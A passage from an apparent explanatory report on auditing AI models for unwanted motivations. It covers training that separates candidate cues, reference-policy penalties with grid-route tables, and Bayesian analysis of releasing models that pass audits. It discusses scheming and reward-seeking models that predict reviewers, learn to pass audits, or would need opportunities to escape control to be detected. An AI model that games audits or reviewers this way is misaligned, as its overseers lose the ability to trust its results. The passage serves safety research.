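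A regulator might instead ask whether any better alternative exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a statistical test for this. The null hypothesis is that no better alternative exists, and failing to reject it does not prove it, because the sample may be too small to reveal a better model.

All these methods require measuring the gap for any model. A developer who trained 60 language models could not rank them by how likely they are to scheme, because that is what the audit is meant to determine. Ruling out unwanted motivations during training would help, because the audit would then have fewer to distinguish.

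### Training that separates the candidates

The most direct method is to add training cases where the intended and unintended cues disagree. Suppose that in 1% of the thermometer data one reading is 1 and the other is −1, and that the outcome still follows their average. Moving weight t from one thermometer to the other now adds about 0.06t² to the error instead of 0.02t². At a tolerance of 0.01, the largest possible shift falls from 0.71 to 0.41, or to 0.21 if 5% of cases are like this.

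Moving the coin in a small share of training episodes worked the same way for the game-playing agent. A developer could do something similar for a coding agent that might want only to pass its tests, by including tasks with faulty tests and having a careful reviewer decide the reward. An agent that cared only about the tests would then lose reward.

However, a reward-seeker or schemer that could predict the reviewer's decisions would do whatever earned reward, so it would lose nothing. Better data can therefore weaken drives towards particular cues, such as test results, but cannot by itself rule out reward-seeking or scheming.

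Adding such cases also requires the developer to know which cues to separate. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a method that requires less knowledge in advance. They train one network with several output layers, or *heads*:

1. Every head learns to give the right answers on the labelled training data.
2. On unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used, training pushes the heads to give answers that are as independent of one another as possible.
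3. A person labels a few inputs on which the heads disagree, and keeps the head that does best.

In a version of the coin game, one head might learn to go right and another to go to the coin. A single example with the coin on the left would then show which head to keep. The method works only if the unlabelled data include situations where the heads would act differently. For a schemer, those might be real opportunities to escape control, which a developer cannot safely provide.

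Developers can also change what a model learns from the same examples. One method, inoculation prompting, can stop an unwanted behaviour in those examples from becoming a general habit. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on Spanish answers written entirely in capitals, with a training prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When that prompt was removed after training, the model still wrote in capitals but answered in English. This is probably because the prompt already accounted for the Spanish, so there was less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

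The developer has to know which trait to name. Training also teaches the model to show the trait when a prompt calls for it, so an auditor should include prompts like those used in training.

### Staying close to a trusted reference

A developer who already has a trusted model can penalise a new one for behaving differently. Shihab and colleagues prove how far this narrows the set of policies. They give each policy π the score

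V(π) − λ × D(π)

where V is its average discounted reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. D is the distance between its occupancy (the share of time it spends taking each action in each state) and that of the reference policy.

Suppose the reference earns the highest possible reward, V*. Its distance from itself is zero, so its score is also V*. If another policy's score is within α of this, then

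V(π) − λ × D(π) ≥ V* − α.

Since V(π) cannot exceed V*, D(π) is at most α/λ. When λ is at least αH, where H is again roughly the number of future steps that matter, every remaining policy is within 1/H of the reference. One ball of that radius covers them all, so the capacity falls to zero.

They checked this on a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest routes. The reference route goes right five times and then down five times, and α is 0.01.

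| Penalty λ | Largest distance allowed | Routes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 252 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 252 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

The smallest detour turns down one square early and then goes right. It misses two of the reference route's ten moves, so its distance is 0.20. A penalty of 0.05 still allows this detour, but a penalty of 0.10 leaves only the reference route.

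The weakness, as Shihab and colleagues acknowledge, is that the developer must already trust the reference. If the reference has a hidden fault, the penalty encourages the new model to keep it. A developer might be able to certify a smaller, less capable model first and use that as the reference. But the theorem assumes that the reference earns the highest possible reward, which a smaller model probably wouldn't, and a strong penalty could stop the new model from improving on it much.

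A policy can also be close to a safe one and still be unsafe. If H is 1,000, an action at a single step accounts for at most a thousandth of the occupancy. A policy that matched the reference except for one harmful act, such as leaking a password, would stay within 1/H of it if everything afterwards went on as before. A capacity of zero would not rule out that policy. Shihab and colleagues add that large systems would need a reliable way to estimate the distance.

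### Choosing a model by its audit result

Instead of narrowing the set, a developer could train a model, audit it, and start again if it fails. Suppose the audit passes every good model but also passes 20% of bad ones. If a share b of the models that training produces are bad, Bayes' rule gives the share of bad models among those that pass:

0.2b / (0.2b + 1 − b).

The table assumes that each new model is independent of the earlier ones and that the developer releases the first to pass.

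| Bad models among those trained | Chance that a model passes | Average number of attempts | Bad models among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.2% | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 92% | 1.1 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 60% | 1.7 | 16.7% |
| 90% | 28% | 3.6 | 64.3% |
| 99% | 20.8% | 4.8 | 95.2% |

A model released after passing a given audit can be almost certainly good or almost certainly bad, depending on how common good motivations are among the models audited. Nobody has measured this base rate for frontier models.

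Retraining until a model passes increases the number of bad models released, but with a known base rate, it does not change the share of bad models among those that pass. Suppose 100 developers each train one model, and 90% of such models are bad. On average, 28 models pass, and 18 of those are bad. If every developer keeps retraining until a model passes, all 100 release one, and about 64 of those are bad.

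When the base rate is unknown, the number of failed attempts is evidence about it. Suppose an auditor thinks the base rate is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. A model that passes at the first attempt has a 16.7% chance of being bad. If three models from the same procedure failed before one passed, the chance rises to 64%, because three failures in a row would be very unlikely at the lower rate. An auditor who sees only the model that passed cannot make this correction, so a developer should report the failures too.

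Reusing the same tests is also a problem because they can miss the same faults each time. Suppose half of the models are bad, and the audit passes 20% of the bad ones because it can never detect their particular fault. A model that passes has a 16.7% chance of being bad, and running the audit again will not change that. A different audit that independently catches 80% of bad models would reduce the chance to 3.8% if the model passed that too.

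The audit becomes weaker still if the developer uses each failure to adjust the training. Some changes may remove the fault, but others may only teach the model to pass the audit. If half of the trained models are still bad but the adjustments raise their pass rate from 20% to 60%, the share of released models that are bad rises from 16.7% to 37.5%. If bad models learn to pass every time, the audit provides no information and the share is 50%.

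Laufer and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a lending rule approves everyone in the development data who repaid, and everyone who applied after the lender started using the model. If no two applicants are identical, the rule is perfectly accurate on the development data and has no approval gap among the later applicants, yet it would be useless to the lender. They conclude that scores on data already seen are not enough to determine whether a model is an acceptable alternative.

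Selecting a model by its test results can mislead even if nobody adjusts the training. Suppose 60 lending models all have a true approval gap of five percentage points, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. If a developer picks the model with the lowest measured gap, that measurement will typically be about 2.7 points, although the model is no better than the others. Measuring the chosen model again on new data would correct the mistake. Alignment audits likewise need some tests that the developer has not used to train, adjust or select the model.
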